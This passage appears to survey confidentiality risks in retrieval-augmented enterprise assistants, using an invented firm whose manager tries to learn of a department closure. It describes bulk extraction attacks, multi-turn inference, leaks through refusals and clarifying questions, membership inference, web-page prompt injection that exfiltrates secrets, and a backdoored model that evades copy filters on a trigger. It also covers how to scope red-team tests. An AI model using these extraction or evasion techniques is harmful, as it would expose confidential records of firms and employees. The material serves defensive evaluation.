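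*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced IKEA, reports a much higher figure, with more than 91% of text passages extracted and a 96% success rate. One of its collections has 112,000 entries, and according to Qi and colleagues the system passed four passages to the model at a time, so extracting 91% of that collection would have taken at least 25,000 questions. The figure therefore probably means that 91% of the retrieved passages were new, not that 91% of a whole collection was extracted. Qi and colleagues define the equivalent score this way, but IKEA scored only 24.5% in their benchmark.

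### A 500-word report in 20 turns

The attacks above collect whatever they can find. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, describe one that targets a specific document. They simulated a company assistant similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot, with access to internal files and an email archive. They instructed it not to reveal confidential material and used a classifier to detect prompt injection. An insider without permission to read a document tried to extract it through a series of mild questions, such as requests to fill in a missing word.

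One paper reports that in one case the attacker rebuilt a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns. The claim appears only in the introduction. The paper does not name the model, give the number of attempts or define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of correct words, the 50 wrong words could include every name and date. The paper also refers to an evaluation section and an appendix that it does not contain. The attack is plausible, but the figure is too poorly documented to use in a risk assessment.

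The paper also derives a minimum number of turns, much like the bound in *Bits Leaked per Query*, by dividing the attacker's initial uncertainty about the secret, in bits, by the most that any answer can add. This minimum doesn't show that any attack will succeed. Suppose the report contains 5,000 bits that the attacker does not know. Recovering them in 20 turns takes 250 bits per answer, which a paragraph copied from the report could easily supply. If each answer revealed only one bit, the attacker would need 5,000 questions. The minimum therefore depends almost entirely on how much each answer is assumed to reveal, and the bound doesn't establish that amount for a real assistant. The analysis also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same question in the same context.

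Access control would have prevented the simulated attack, since the insider had no permission to read the report.

### When volume matters

The manager is allowed to open every payroll total and the whole hiring calendar, so copying them through the assistant is only more convenient than downloading them. This may still worry the firm, for example if the manager is about to join a competitor, but it is the familiar problem of staff copying files. A firm that restricts or records bulk downloads should apply the same policy to the assistant, because otherwise staff could use the assistant to get around it. Limiting questions gains the firm little if downloads are unrestricted.

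The threat is more serious when people may ask questions but not open the documents. Yao and colleagues give the example of a paid support assistant that draws on a supplier's private fault records. If a customer who pays for answers to particular problems can rebuild most of the records and sell them, the interface no longer keeps them private. Similarly, a firm may let an outside inspector ask questions about its contracts without providing copies.

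When users have permission to receive individual answers but not the whole collection, volume alone can turn permitted use into a breach. The scope confinement test of Baig and colleagues would miss this, because the user is allowed to draw on every passage returned. The threat model therefore needs a limit on quantity. The limit might be that no customer should obtain more than a tenth of the fault records in a year, or that no customer should obtain enough of them to answer most questions without the service. The second limit is closer to the harm but harder to monitor.

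### Limits on volume

A cap on questions slows extraction. At ten questions a day, copying half of the SciDocs collection with SNAPRAG would take 21 working days, and reaching 70% of Yao and colleagues' hardest collection with ordinary questions would take 404 working days. Fetching fewer passages per question also slows extraction. On that collection, RAGCrawler reached about 28% within 1,000 queries when the system fetched five passages per query, and more than 60% when it fetched 20. However, fetching fewer passages gives honest users worse answers when an answer depends on many documents.

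A limit of ten questions a day would also seriously burden an inspector who has a week to review hundreds of contracts. The number of questions is a crude measure of exposure, because 200 questions about the same three contracts reveal far less than 200 questions spread across many contracts.

A better budget would count the different passages that the search has returned for each user. The operator can calculate this figure exactly from the retrieval logs, though an attacker can't. Someone who keeps returning to the same contracts would use little of the budget. The inspector might still exceed it, so someone would need the authority to raise the limit.

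People can get around any individual budget by combining answers from several accounts. If each user may reach 10% of the collection, ten people who divide the subjects among themselves could reach all of it. Analysts have to state whether they assume that users might pool their answers. The operator could count the passages reached by a whole team or customer, but a busy team may reach most of the collection through normal work.

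Session monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in a conversation. Balashov and colleagues' detector considers, among other things, how closely each question resembles the previous one, how unusual its wording is and whether the model refused. It caught 90% of attack conversations when it wrongly flagged 10% of innocent ones, and 75% when it wrongly flagged 5%. The paper's introduction gives 96% instead of 75%, with no explanation for the difference. The researchers generated the test conversations themselves, so real staff might trigger more false alarms.

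A monitor that looks for similar questions might reveal a manager who keeps asking about one memo. Similarity is a weak sign of bulk extraction, because SNAPRAG and RAGCrawler both discard queries that resemble earlier ones, so their questions range widely, as a new employee's might. Yao and colleagues suggest tracing how a user's queries relate to each other over time, but they did not test this. The monitor would also have to follow the account across conversations.

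The operator can also compare answers with the stored documents and block long copied passages, as Wang and colleagues did with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5. This filter should stop SNAPRAG's plain copies but would let most of RAGCrawler's answers through. In *RAGLeak*, a tampered model gets past it by encoding the retrieved text whenever a query contains a secret trigger. The attacker must first get the tampered model into the firm's system, which the manager cannot do from a chat window.

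### What a live test would settle

The published coverage figures mostly come from public collections of 1,000 documents, often with weak defences or none. *ALDEN* (2026), for example, reports better extraction than earlier attacks but tests no defences or content filters. A firm can therefore learn more by testing its own system.

A firm could first use several months of retrieval logs to count how many different passages each honest user reached, recording the counts for the heaviest users separately. A tester with an ordinary account could then run two attacks on the real collection at the permitted rate, one with copying commands and one with natural questions. The logs would show how much of the collection each attack reached. To find out how much the tester learned, the firm could write questions whose answers appear only in its documents, then test the same model on them with and without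 the responses the tester collected.

Suppose the heaviest honest users reach 3% of the collection in a month, and a substitute assistant becomes useful only after an attacker has reached 30%. A monthly limit of 5% would delay a single attacker by about six months without interrupting honest users. If honest users reach 30% too, no volume limit can stop an attacker without also stopping them, and the firm would have to decide whether to let people question the whole collection. Repeating the test with five accounts that share their results would show how much sharing shortens the delay.

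## What refusals and yes-or-no answers reveal

A refusal can reveal a secret if the decision to refuse depends on the secret. *Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed this for databases of confidential figures. Most leakage tests nonetheless count a refusal as a success for the defence.

Suppose a database records how many sick days each of five employees took, and a user has learned that the highest number is 10. The user then asks for the highest number among the first four employees. An answer below 10 would reveal that the fifth employee took 10 days, while an answer of 10 would expose nobody. An auditor, software that checks each question against the earlier answers, might refuse only when the answer is below 10. The user could then infer from the refusal that the fifth employee took 10 days.

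In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov gives an example in which one refusal reveals three values. A user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest. The answer would expose a number only if all three were 5, so a refusal reveals that they are.

A refusal can also cause harm when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, three numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from narrowing any of them to a range of one unit. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, which reveals that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be 99 or more, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50. The auditor's check classed the second question as harmless because it didn't account for what the refusal had revealed.

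### Refusals that a user could have predicted

The 2014 paper *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes one remedy, an auditor that calculates everything a user can deduce from each refusal and accounts for it when checking later questions. This calculation is possible for sums, maximums and similar figures, but nobody can do it for a refusal that a language model words in its own way.

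Kenthapadi and colleagues instead proposed a simulatable auditor, which decides whether to refuse using only the questions and the earlier answers. The user has the same information and could have predicted the decision, so the decision reveals nothing new about the data:

Pr[data | questions, answers, decision] = Pr[data | questions, answers].

However, the auditor must refuse some harmless questions. In the sick-day example, it has to refuse regardless of the data, because answering might expose the fifth employee. If there are no ties and each employee is equally likely to have taken the most sick days, the answer would have been harmless four times out of five. With 20 employees and a question that leaves out one of them, it would have been harmless 95% of the time.

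Unnecessary refusals can be much more common when the secret is a yes or a no. Suppose a user asks how many of ten named people are on a redundancy list. An answer of 0 or 10 would reveal everyone's status, so an auditor that refuses whenever an answer might expose someone can never answer this question. Only two of the 1,024 possible lists give either of those answers. If each person is as likely to be on the list as off it, independently of the others, more than 99.8% of the refusals would withhold an answer that reveals nobody's status with certainty. Shmatikov notes that the solution seems to be an auditor that looks at the actual data, but looking at the data is what makes refusals informative.

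Kenthapadi and colleagues also proposed a probabilistic definition of privacy, which they used to audit sums. The definition allows answers that barely change the probability that a confidential value lies in any given small range.

### Three replies about the memo

A model that has the restructuring memo in its prompt can base its refusals on what the memo says, so its refusals are not simulatable. They may even contain the secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports 895 adversarial trials in which the model had already received a protected value. The value appeared in 52 final answers, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted it. The leaks came mainly from a few of the nine configurations, and three never leaked. A tester who counted every refusal as safe would have missed those 27 leaks. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that when a system is supposed to forget documents,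 its refusal rate measures compliance with a policy, not whether the knowledge is gone.

Even a refusal that quotes nothing can reveal information. Suppose the team manager asks whether any department is about to close. The firm could choose among three replies.

| Reply | When the assistant gives it | What it reveals about the memo | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss that" | Only when a restricted file matches the question | That such a file exists | Little, since the reply is true and tells honest staff to ask a person |
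| "I found nothing" | When no file the manager may open matches | Nothing, if the search never covers the memo | Staff may conclude that no closure is planned |
| A refusal of the whole topic | For every question about closures, whether or not a file exists | Nothing, if the firm set the rule before it planned the closure | Staff lose answers to harmless questions |

A refusal such as "I can't discuss that" reveals the most when it depends on what the memo says. Suppose the assistant refuses to say whether logistics will close but says "no" about every other department. The manager can then treat a refusal as a "yes" and ask about several departments at once. Eight departments and twelve months give 96 possibilities, and seven yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one, because 2⁷ = 128. If the assistant refuses inconsistently, the manager can ask each of the seven questions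 28 times within a budget of 200.

The assistant can safely reply "I found nothing" if access control removes the memo before the search. It would give the same reply if nobody had ever written the memo, and the manager could have predicted that reply by reading the permitted files. To avoid misleading the manager, the assistant should say that it found nothing "in the files you can open". Otherwise the manager might rely on the reply to reassure a worried colleague in logistics.

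The same reply, "I don't know", is a lie if the model has read the memo and the operator has told it to deny knowing anything. Curious users, honest staff and anyone testing the system by reading its answers can't easily tell this lie from an honest "I don't know". *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) examined 212 "I don't know" replies from systems in which an attacker had planted documents to provoke refusals. When the researchers removed the instruction to say "I don't know", 206 of the replies became open refusals.

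An empty result can reveal confidential information when the user is allowed to search every record. *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (2026) describes a system that sorts records into buckets and stores only the buckets that contain something, so a query that leads to a missing bucket proves that the record is absent. Similarly, if a clerk is allowed to search an index of misconduct complaints and gets the answer "I found nothing" about a named colleague, the clerk learns that the index contains no complaint about that colleague.

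A refusal of the whole topic reveals nothing about the memo if it depends only on the question. The firm therefore has to write the rule in advance and apply it to every department. If the firm adds closures to the list of forbidden topics in the week the board approves the memo, the change in behaviour is a strong clue. The rule also blocks legitimate questions, such as a recruiter asking which departments are hiring or an employee asking about the notice period for redundancy. A narrower rule would allow both questions, but then the manager could also ask which departments are hiring.

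The reply has to be the same whether or not a confidential document exists, and in more than its wording. Zhang lists citations, logs and timing among the things a system may expose. If the assistant searches every document and then removes a confidential memo from the results, "I found nothing" might take slightly longer than it would if the memo didn't exist.

A firm can measure all this by comparing its assistant with a copy whose index never contained the memo, as suggested for the honest-but-curious user. Suppose the assistant refuses a question 60% of the time and the copy refuses it 10% of the time. A user who guesses that the memo exists whenever the assistant refuses would be right in 60% of cases when it exists and wrong in 10% of cases when it doesn't. The difference, 0.5, is the user's advantage from that one question.

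### The membership game

Arzanipour and colleagues define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who runs the system, and an adversary:

1. The challenger flips a fair coin. On one side it picks a target document from the collection, and on the other it picks one from outside.
2. The adversary submits one query, and the system answers it.
3. The challenger gives the adversary the query, the answer and the target document.
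4. The adversary guesses whether the target was in the collection.

An adversary who guesses at random wins half the time. The system has membership privacy if no efficient adversary's chance of winning differs from one half by more than a negligible amount, δ.

The game allows the adversary only one query and, read literally, requires the adversary to submit it before seeing the target document, so the adversary can't ask about that document. Actual attackers write their questions from the target document. A system could therefore pass this test and still fail against a user who asks five well-aimed questions.

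Arzanipour and colleagues wrongly claim that if the retriever is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the adversary's advantage is at most δ. With the common choice of δ = 0.0001, that bound would make membership inference practically impossible whatever the value of ε. But differential privacy also lets the probability of an answer differ by a factor of e^ε, so the advantage can exceed δ.

The correct limit follows from two inequalities that Zhang gives. Let α be the adversary's rate of false alarms and β the rate of missed documents. Then

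α + e^ε β ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε α + β ≥ 1 − δ.

Adding the two inequalities gives (1 + e^ε)(α + β) ≥ 2(1 − δ). The advantage is 1 − α − β, so it is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1). *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* derives the same limit for trained models. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the limit is about 0.46, whereas the claim by Arzanipour and colleagues would make it zero.

A simple system reaches the limit on an adversary's advantage. When asked whether it holds a document, it answers correctly with probability 73.1% and incorrectly otherwise. The ratio of the two probabilities is e, so the system is differentially private with ε = 1 and δ = 0. An adversary who believes the answer has an advantage of 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.46.

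Repeating the question increases the adversary's advantage if the system draws fresh randomness each time. The majority of five answers is then right about 88% of the time, which is an advantage of 0.75. *Private-RAG* found that applying a method designed for one answer separately to every question could require a total ε of 1,000 before the answers became useful. At that ε, the upper limit on the adversary's advantage is practically 1.

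### Attacks with five questions

Recent attacks need few questions and no special access. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has a copy of a document and wants to know whether the assistant's collection contains it. The attacker sees only the text of the answers. One model writes five open questions about different parts of the document, each introduced by a short summary that helps the search find the document. A second model checks whether the document supports at least one sentence of each answer. A supported answer counts as evidence that the document is in the collection, and an "I don't know" counts as evidence that it isn't.

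The researchers compared this with the attack in *Riddle Me This!*, which asks questions that the system answers with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They used three public collections of scientific documents, each with 1,000 documents in the index and 1,000 outside it. Each score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen document in the index ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The "noise" columns show the results with a defence that perturbs the answers in a way similar to differential privacy. Phi4-14B, a small open model, wrote the answers.

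| Collection | Yes-or-no questions | Yes-or-no, with noise | Open questions | Open, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 0.756 | 0.518 | 0.989 | 0.913 |
| SCIDOCS | 0.915 | 0.543 | 0.991 | 0.916 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.816 | 0.487 | 0.893 | 0.836 |

Both attacks used five questions per document. This favours the attack that asks open questions, because the yes-or-no attack works best with about 30. The manager could ask 30 questions about each of six documents, or five about each of 40.

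Noise made the yes-or-no attack no better than guessing but had little effect on the attack that used open questions. Noise can reverse a one-word answer, but a paragraph makes several claims, and the attacker needs only one that the document supports. According to Zhang, the low attack scores reported for *Private-RAG*, a differentially private system, came from the yes-or-no attack, so they don't establish that the system would withstand open questions.

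An average score can hide how useful an attack is. On SCIDOCS, the open questions identified 91% of the documents in the collection while wrongly flagging 1% of the documents outside it. The yes-or-no attack identified none at the same false-positive rate. At the open questions' rates, about 91% of the positive results would be correct if one in ten of an attacker's candidates were in the collection, but fewer than half would be if only one in a hundred were. The open-question attack was weaker with other models, and its scores fell to 0.76–0.84 with the smallest, Gemma2-2B.

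Detection doesn't offer much protection yet. GPT-4 flagged about 6% of the open questions on two of the collections and 26% on the third. Mirabel, a detector that looks for queries unusually close to a single document, caught 45–99% of these questions but also flagged 52–88% of harmless ones. The attack may be easier to spot than these figures suggest, because the example question Nguyen and colleagues print includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the system lacks the information, which few employees would write.

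A bigger obstacle for the manager is that the attack requires a copy of the document. It would suit someone who had a leaked draft of the memo and wanted to know whether the firm had filed it. The manager would instead have to invent a memo for each of the 96 combinations of department and month. At five questions per memo, that takes 480 questions, more than double the budget, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the attack works with invented documents.

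Access control defeats the attack whatever the attacker holds. When the researchers switched off retrieval, the scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.52. If the search never returns a memo to the manager, the manager can't distinguish it from a document outside the collection. *E-MIA* (2026), which tests systems with exam-style questions, describes the attacker's aim as learning whether a document is in the collection or whether the system can retrieve it. When access control filters documents before the search, the manager can learn only whether the system can retrieve the document.

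Other parts of the interface may also leak information. *BudgetLeak* (2025) found that limiting answer length affects answers about documents in the collection differently from answers about documents outside it. Users can often set this limit through a programming interface, though not in an ordinary chat window.

### Questions the assistant asks

An assistant can also reveal confidential information by asking for clarification. Suppose the manager asks what will change in the autumn, and the assistant replies, "Do you mean the new payroll software or the closure of logistics?" The manager now knows which department will close, even though the assistant hasn't answered the question or quoted a document.

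*Sensitivity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Intent Clarification* (Larooij, 2026) discusses this risk for freedom-of-information requests. Citizens often ask for government records in broad terms, and officials who know the files help them narrow the request. A model could do this instead by searching the files and asking clarifying questions based on what it finds. Some of those files contain information that the government may not release, so the model would also have to withhold it. Larooij points out that an attack here would have to examine the system's questions, whereas existing membership attacks examine its answers.

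The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It proposes that researchers first define the attack, including what the attacker knows and whether the secret is a passage, a document or a whole collection. They should then build defences into the search, since Larooij expects attackers to keep finding ways around instructions to the model and defenders to keep revising them. Finally, they should measure how often attacks succeed and how much the clarifying questions still help people find relevant documents. Larooij names two collections with suitable labels, Avocado and SARA, but has not yet used them for this.

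One of the two listed defences replaces documents with broader descriptions, such as topics, so that each document looks the same as at least *k* others. The other adds noise to the search results, so that a clarifying question about a subject no longer proves that the collection contains a document on it. Larooij argues that noise may do less harm to clarifying questions than to ordinary answers, because a clarifying question doesn't have to state a fact.

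Grouping documents and adding noise both have gaps that an experiment would need to examine. Grouping keeps the closure secret only if the group covers other subjects too. If the memo, a budget draft and a dozen emails all concern logistics, they could form a group of 14 whose shared topic is the secret. Noise might lead the assistant to ask about a closure that nobody has planned, and a journalist or a worried employee could take the question as a hint.

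The firm can avoid the problem by letting the assistant base its questions to the manager only on files the manager may open. This doesn't work for freedom of information requests, where the person asking can't yet open any of the files. The assistant could still ask everyone the same questions, such as which department and which years they mean. Those questions reveal nothing, but they help less than an official who knows what is in the archive would.

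## What a security analysis should say about its scope

An assistant can reveal a confidential memo through a quotation, a refusal or a clarifying question, and no single analysis tests every route. Readers can judge a result only if the analysts state what they assumed, tried and left out.

### What a test or a proof can establish

If the assistant reveals the contents of the restructuring memo even once to someone using the team manager's login, that transcript is enough to prove that it leaks. To prove that it doesn't leak, an analyst has to cover every question the manager might ask.

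Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, describe this difference mathematically. An analyst must first choose a set of allowed prompts D, fix how the model selects its words, and write a rule for deciding which outputs are leaks. If *q*(*p*) is the probability that prompt *p* produces a leak, the assistant stays within a risk limit τ only when

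*q*(*p*) ≤ τ for every *p* in D.

Anyone can quickly check whether a transcript contains a leak. But Feng and Stiller prove that checking that no prompt causes a leak is co-NP-complete for general models, even without randomness, so no known method is fast in every case.

They also planted secrets in models and ran every prompt in sets of 4,096. In 30 cases, at least one prompt leaked the secret. A tester who ran only 256 randomly chosen prompts would have found no leak in about 41% of those cases. Running the prompts in batches instead of one at a time also changed the verdict in one of 48 cases.

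A proof can cover every question if it relies on software that keeps the memo out of the model's prompt. Baig and colleagues' guarantee works this way, but it rests on assumptions about permissions and database connections that the firm still has to check. If a defence relies on the model's behaviour, the firm can usually test only a sample of questions.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for generalizing from such a sample. The sample must be large enough, the prompts must resemble those in real use, and a pass must reflect a general property of the model rather than familiarity with the test. Three hundred questions from a public benchmark might meet the first condition but could still fail the other two, because they would not concern this firm's hiring calendar and the developer may have trained the model on them.

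### How three studies state their limits

Serpa and colleagues, who extracted random codes from 300 models, state that their study covers direct requests from a user, in one or more turns and in several languages. They exclude attacks through retrieved documents and secrets that have a meaning, such as credentials or financial data. The firm can therefore see that its own case differs, since the memo has a meaning and would reach the model through a search.

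Serpa and colleagues also explain that a disclosed code proves the model put a user's request above the operator's instruction at least once, but not that the same model would disclose a salary. If a model kept the code secret, that proves only that the attempted techniques failed.

*SD-RAG*, which redacts passages before the answering model reads them, splits its assumptions between its threat model and its limitations section. In the threat model, the attacker can send any prompt, but the document collection is trusted. The researchers consider this realistic for a small organisation where only trusted people can edit documents. The threat model also assumes that the redacting model was never trained on the sensitive data. The researchers state only in the limitations section that they assume the attacker has no prior knowledge of the documents and that they did not study malicious questioning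 over several turns.

The paper's summary claims "strong resilience to prompt injection attacks", but the experiment used one simple handwritten template for the injected instruction. Someone who read only the summary might expect the method to withstand the manager, who has heard the office talk and can ask 200 questions.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* distinguishes a static attacker, who knows the agent's tools but not its defence, from an adaptive attacker, who also knows the defence and writes attacks to evade it. The paper's own attacks are static, so it does not treat zero successes in 43 attacks on a small Llama model as evidence that the model is safe.

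That caution is justified, but the manager's case differs from the study more than the word "static" suggests. In the study, the user is trusted and every attack comes from text that someone else planted. "Adaptive" here means only that the attacker knows the defence, so an analysis of the manager's case should also state whether the tester changes the questions in response to earlier answers.

### Exclusions that change the conclusion

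An analysis of the manager can reasonably leave out planted instructions, because they involve a different attacker and victim. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no login and controls only a web page. The attacker puts instructions in the page's title, description, links or text. When an innocent user asks an assistant to summarise the page, the model may follow them and send secret data to the attacker's server. This happened in 423 of 480 runs, and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless.

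The rate is high partly because Lan and colleagues used one small model, placed the secret directly in its context and gave it only minimal instructions. But testers who read the manager's transcripts would never find such an attack, because it would happen in someone else's session and the data would leave through a network request. The remedies also differ. In a smaller test where every attack succeeded without a defense, a warning in the operator's instructions cut the success rate to 67%, while a list of permitted web domains stopped every attack.

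Most tests of a curious user also assume one person with their own login. Five managers working together could ask 1,000 questions instead of 200, and might be able to open more files between them. A thief with the head of personnel's password could ask for the memo directly, and the assistant would be right to answer. An administrator could read the index or switch off the search filter without asking the assistant anything. The company that hosts the model may see the memo whenever the head of personnel asks about it. A test of the manager's questions gives the firm no information about these cases.

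Testers who save only the text of each answer can't later check whether the assistant reveals the memo's existence by responding more slowly. Testers will also miss a cache fault unless the head of personnel asks about the closure first.

What the model and the testers already know can also change the result. The model might have learned of the closure in training, for example from a newspaper article, and the search filter can't block that knowledge. The firm can check for this by switching off the search and asking the same questions. Testers from outside the firm know less than the manager, so they may see no significance in an answer about autumn vacancies unless someone first tells them the office rumours.

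A new test account may lack old permissions that a real one has kept. A manager who once worked in personnel might still belong to a group that can open the memo, so testers should use a copy of a real manager's account.

Even a sound result can go out of date. Serpa and colleagues fixed their list of models on 6 October 2026 and warn that the same model name may later refer to a different version. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) uses six properties of a system to decide which of 41 risks apply. For example, moving the model to an outside cloud provider makes three confidentiality risks more severe, and turning on conversation memory adds another risk. New documents can also make a result out of date, since April's payroll total can reveal a salary that March's total did not.

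### What a test with no leaks proves

Suppose that every question leaks with the same probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* questions produce no leak is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The table gives this limit for four clean tests. The last column shows what the limit would mean for the manager, calculated with the repetition formula.

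| Questions without a leak | Upper limit for the leak rate | Chance of at least one leak in 200 questions at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 18% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 5% |

Even after three hundred answers without a leak, the leak rate could still be high enough that the manager would probably succeed. An analysis should also name its statistical method. For zero successes in 43 attacks, this formula gives an upper limit of 6.7%, while *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* reports 8.2% because it uses a two-sided interval.

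The limits hold only for independent questions drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the 300 questions are 15 questions in 20 wordings each, and the wordings behave alike, they may provide little more evidence than 15 questions would. The limits also do not apply when someone chooses the questions. An average leak rate of 0.1% is compatible with one question in a thousand causing a leak every time, and the manager needs to find only one such question.

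The firm can partly solve this by counting campaigns instead of questions. In each campaign, one tester plays the manager, adapts to the answers and stops after 200 questions. Sixty campaigns without a success would put the upper limit on the success rate of similar testers at 5% per campaign, provided the testers did not share advice. This takes 12,000 questions, as in the last row of the table, but it allows for adaptation. The limit would still not apply to a more skilled tester or a different memo.

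A clean test result is also weak evidence of safety if a leaky assistant would have passed too. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* audits a benchmark that delivered only 4 of its 43 planted instructions to the agent but counted all 43 as attacks. Kaur shows how to measure this problem by comparing how often an attack succeeds against unsafe and safe systems. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of leaky assistants and appears to succeed against 10% of sound ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the assistant is leaky by a factor of nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns cut the odds by a factor of less than eight.

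The firm can check its testers by giving them a copy of the assistant with the search filter switched off. If they can't extract the memo from that copy, their failure to extract it from the real assistant is weak evidence that the memo is safe.

### Deciding what counts as a leak

The leak rate also depends on how leaks are scored, and scoring by keyword has the same weaknesses as filtering by keyword. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a search for fixed patterns never raised a false alarm but found only 8% of the leaks, because most were paraphrases or similar disclosures.

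Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an output leaks confidential information. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) combines a phrase search with a judge that labels each output as an exact disclosure, a paraphrase, an inference about a category, or no leak. Two people from outside the research team rescored a sample of 130 outputs from those that were hardest to score.

Judges make mistakes as well. The judge in *AgentLeak* missed about 7% of leaks and wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless passages. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 92% of 50 tasks (95% confidence interval 81–97%). In *PrivacyBench* (2025), it agreed with a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations. Judges this accurate can distinguish a defence that leaks 20% of the time from one that leaks 60%, but they can't establish a leak rate of 1% by themselves. At the 6.2% rate in *AgentLeak*, 12,000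 harmless answers would produce about 740 false alarms. People could check those, but they would also have to read a random sample of the other answers to estimate how many leaks the judge missed.

A security analysis needs a separate rule for partial disclosures. *PrivacyBench* counts a leak only when an answer reveals the core details of a secret completely and explicitly, so an answer that gave the month of the closure without the department might not count. *MemLeak* (2026) takes a majority vote among three judges and treats ambiguous votes as "no leak", so one vote for a leak and two ambiguous votes count as no leak. Neither rule is wrong, but a firm that adopts one should also report how many partial or disputed cases it left out.

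An invented answer can look like a leak. The judge in *Need to Know* (2026) lists made-up sensitive details separately, and the judge in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) must confirm that the answer revealed the true value. Even a true value may be a lucky guess. If the assistant picked one of eight departments at random in each of 200 answers, about 25 answers would correctly name logistics. The firm can estimate how many correct guesses to expect by asking the same questions of a copy of the assistant that never had the memo.

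An analysis also has to list the languages of the questions and identify who scored the answers in each. A test that finds no leaks in English doesn't measure the leak rate in Polish, and a reviewer who can't read Polish may overlook a leak. The analysis should also report how many times each question was asked. Larsen found that, for one model, classifying prompts from a single response gave a different result from the majority of 20 responses for about 7.5% of prompts, and that asking three times reduced this to about 5%.

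Finally, a test should measure how often the system refuses people who are entitled to an answer. In the benchmark that *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* audits, missing files made some legitimate tasks fail, and the scoring counted these failures as false refusals by the defence, even in runs with no defence. In the corrected test of GPT-5.6 Terra, adding a second model to review each action raised the failure rate for legitimate tasks from 7.7% to 11.5% without stopping the one successful attack. The firm should therefore have the head of personnel ask about the memo both with and without the defence, to see how many failures the defence causes.

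### A scope statement for the invented firm

The firm could publish a statement like this one, with invented results:

> The firm tested whether a team manager could use the assistant to learn which department will close, or in which month. Sixty testers each used a copy of a real manager's account, which has access to the payroll totals and the hiring calendar but not the restructuring memo. They knew the office rumours and how the search filter works. Each asked 200 questions in English, Spanish or Polish and adapted them to the answers. Two reviewers read every answer and counted any correct disclosure, including paraphrases and hints, unless the permitted files alone supported it. The reviewers found no disclosures, so the success rate for similar testers is probably below 5%. The head of personnel received correct answers to 97 of 100 questions about the memo. The firm did not test planted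 instructions, colluding users, stolen passwords, administrators, the provider, timing or cached answers. The result applies to the model, documents and permissions of 1 December 2026.

The exception for permitted files is easy to overlook. Even after sixty clean campaigns, those files could reveal the closure, so the firm has to test them separately.

A supplier might shorten the whole statement to "resists curious users". Nobody could check that claim, because "curious" might mean asking one polite question or 200 careful ones, and "resists" might mean that most attempts fail or that all of them do. For a checkable claim, the supplier has to specify the login, the number of questions, the test of success and a rate, for example, "Fewer than 5% of testers with a team manager's login learn the department or the month within 200 questions, beyond what their own files support."

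An auditor could then repeat the test with 60 new testers. If eight or more succeeded, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because a true rate of 5% would produce that many successes only about 1% of the time. A single success would be compatible with the claim, but the firm could no longer report that testers had found no leaks.

### Whether exclusions excuse weak systems

Critics can object that a long list of exclusions protects the supplier more than the firm. A supplier could exclude reworded questions, repeated questions and questions in any language but English, then truthfully report that nobody extracted the memo. Few buyers would read the list closely enough to notice that it excluded all the methods a curious manager would try.

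Defenders of such lists of limits can argue that omitting them would hide the system's weaknesses without fixing them. Unstated limits can also make a system look worse than it is. An earlier benchmark reported that attacks on the small Llama model succeeded 62.8% of the time. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* corrected how the attacks were delivered and scored, and the rate fell to zero. The benchmark had kept only overall percentages, so readers of its reports could not have found the faults.

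The reply is more convincing, but the critics are right that disclosing an exclusion doesn't always justify it. The firm can leave stolen passwords out of this test if another team is responsible for login security, but not reworded questions, which are central to the risk it wants to measure. For each threat it excludes, the analysis should name who deals with it. If nobody does, the analysis should report the threat beside the main result, where the board will see it.

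### Threats with little published research

Little published work addresses some of the threats the firm excludes. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* separates attacks on a target fixed in advance from broader attacks, which affect many future queries or recover unknown content through repeated or adaptive questions. In the survey, 31 of 64 attack papers address broader attacks, but only 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of 15 evaluations do. One of the two defences replaces the documents with a synthetic collection. The other, SEAL-Tag, tracks what a series of answers reveals together, which is close to what the firm would need against a manager who combines permitted answers.

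The survey also finds that researchers rarely test defences against attackers who know how the defences work, and that they measure leaks in units that can't be compared with each other, such as membership scores and exact matches. It proposes that every study report the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, the system's configuration, any loss of usefulness and the uncertainty of the results. Studies of confidentiality should also report the share of content recovered and the number of queries it took.

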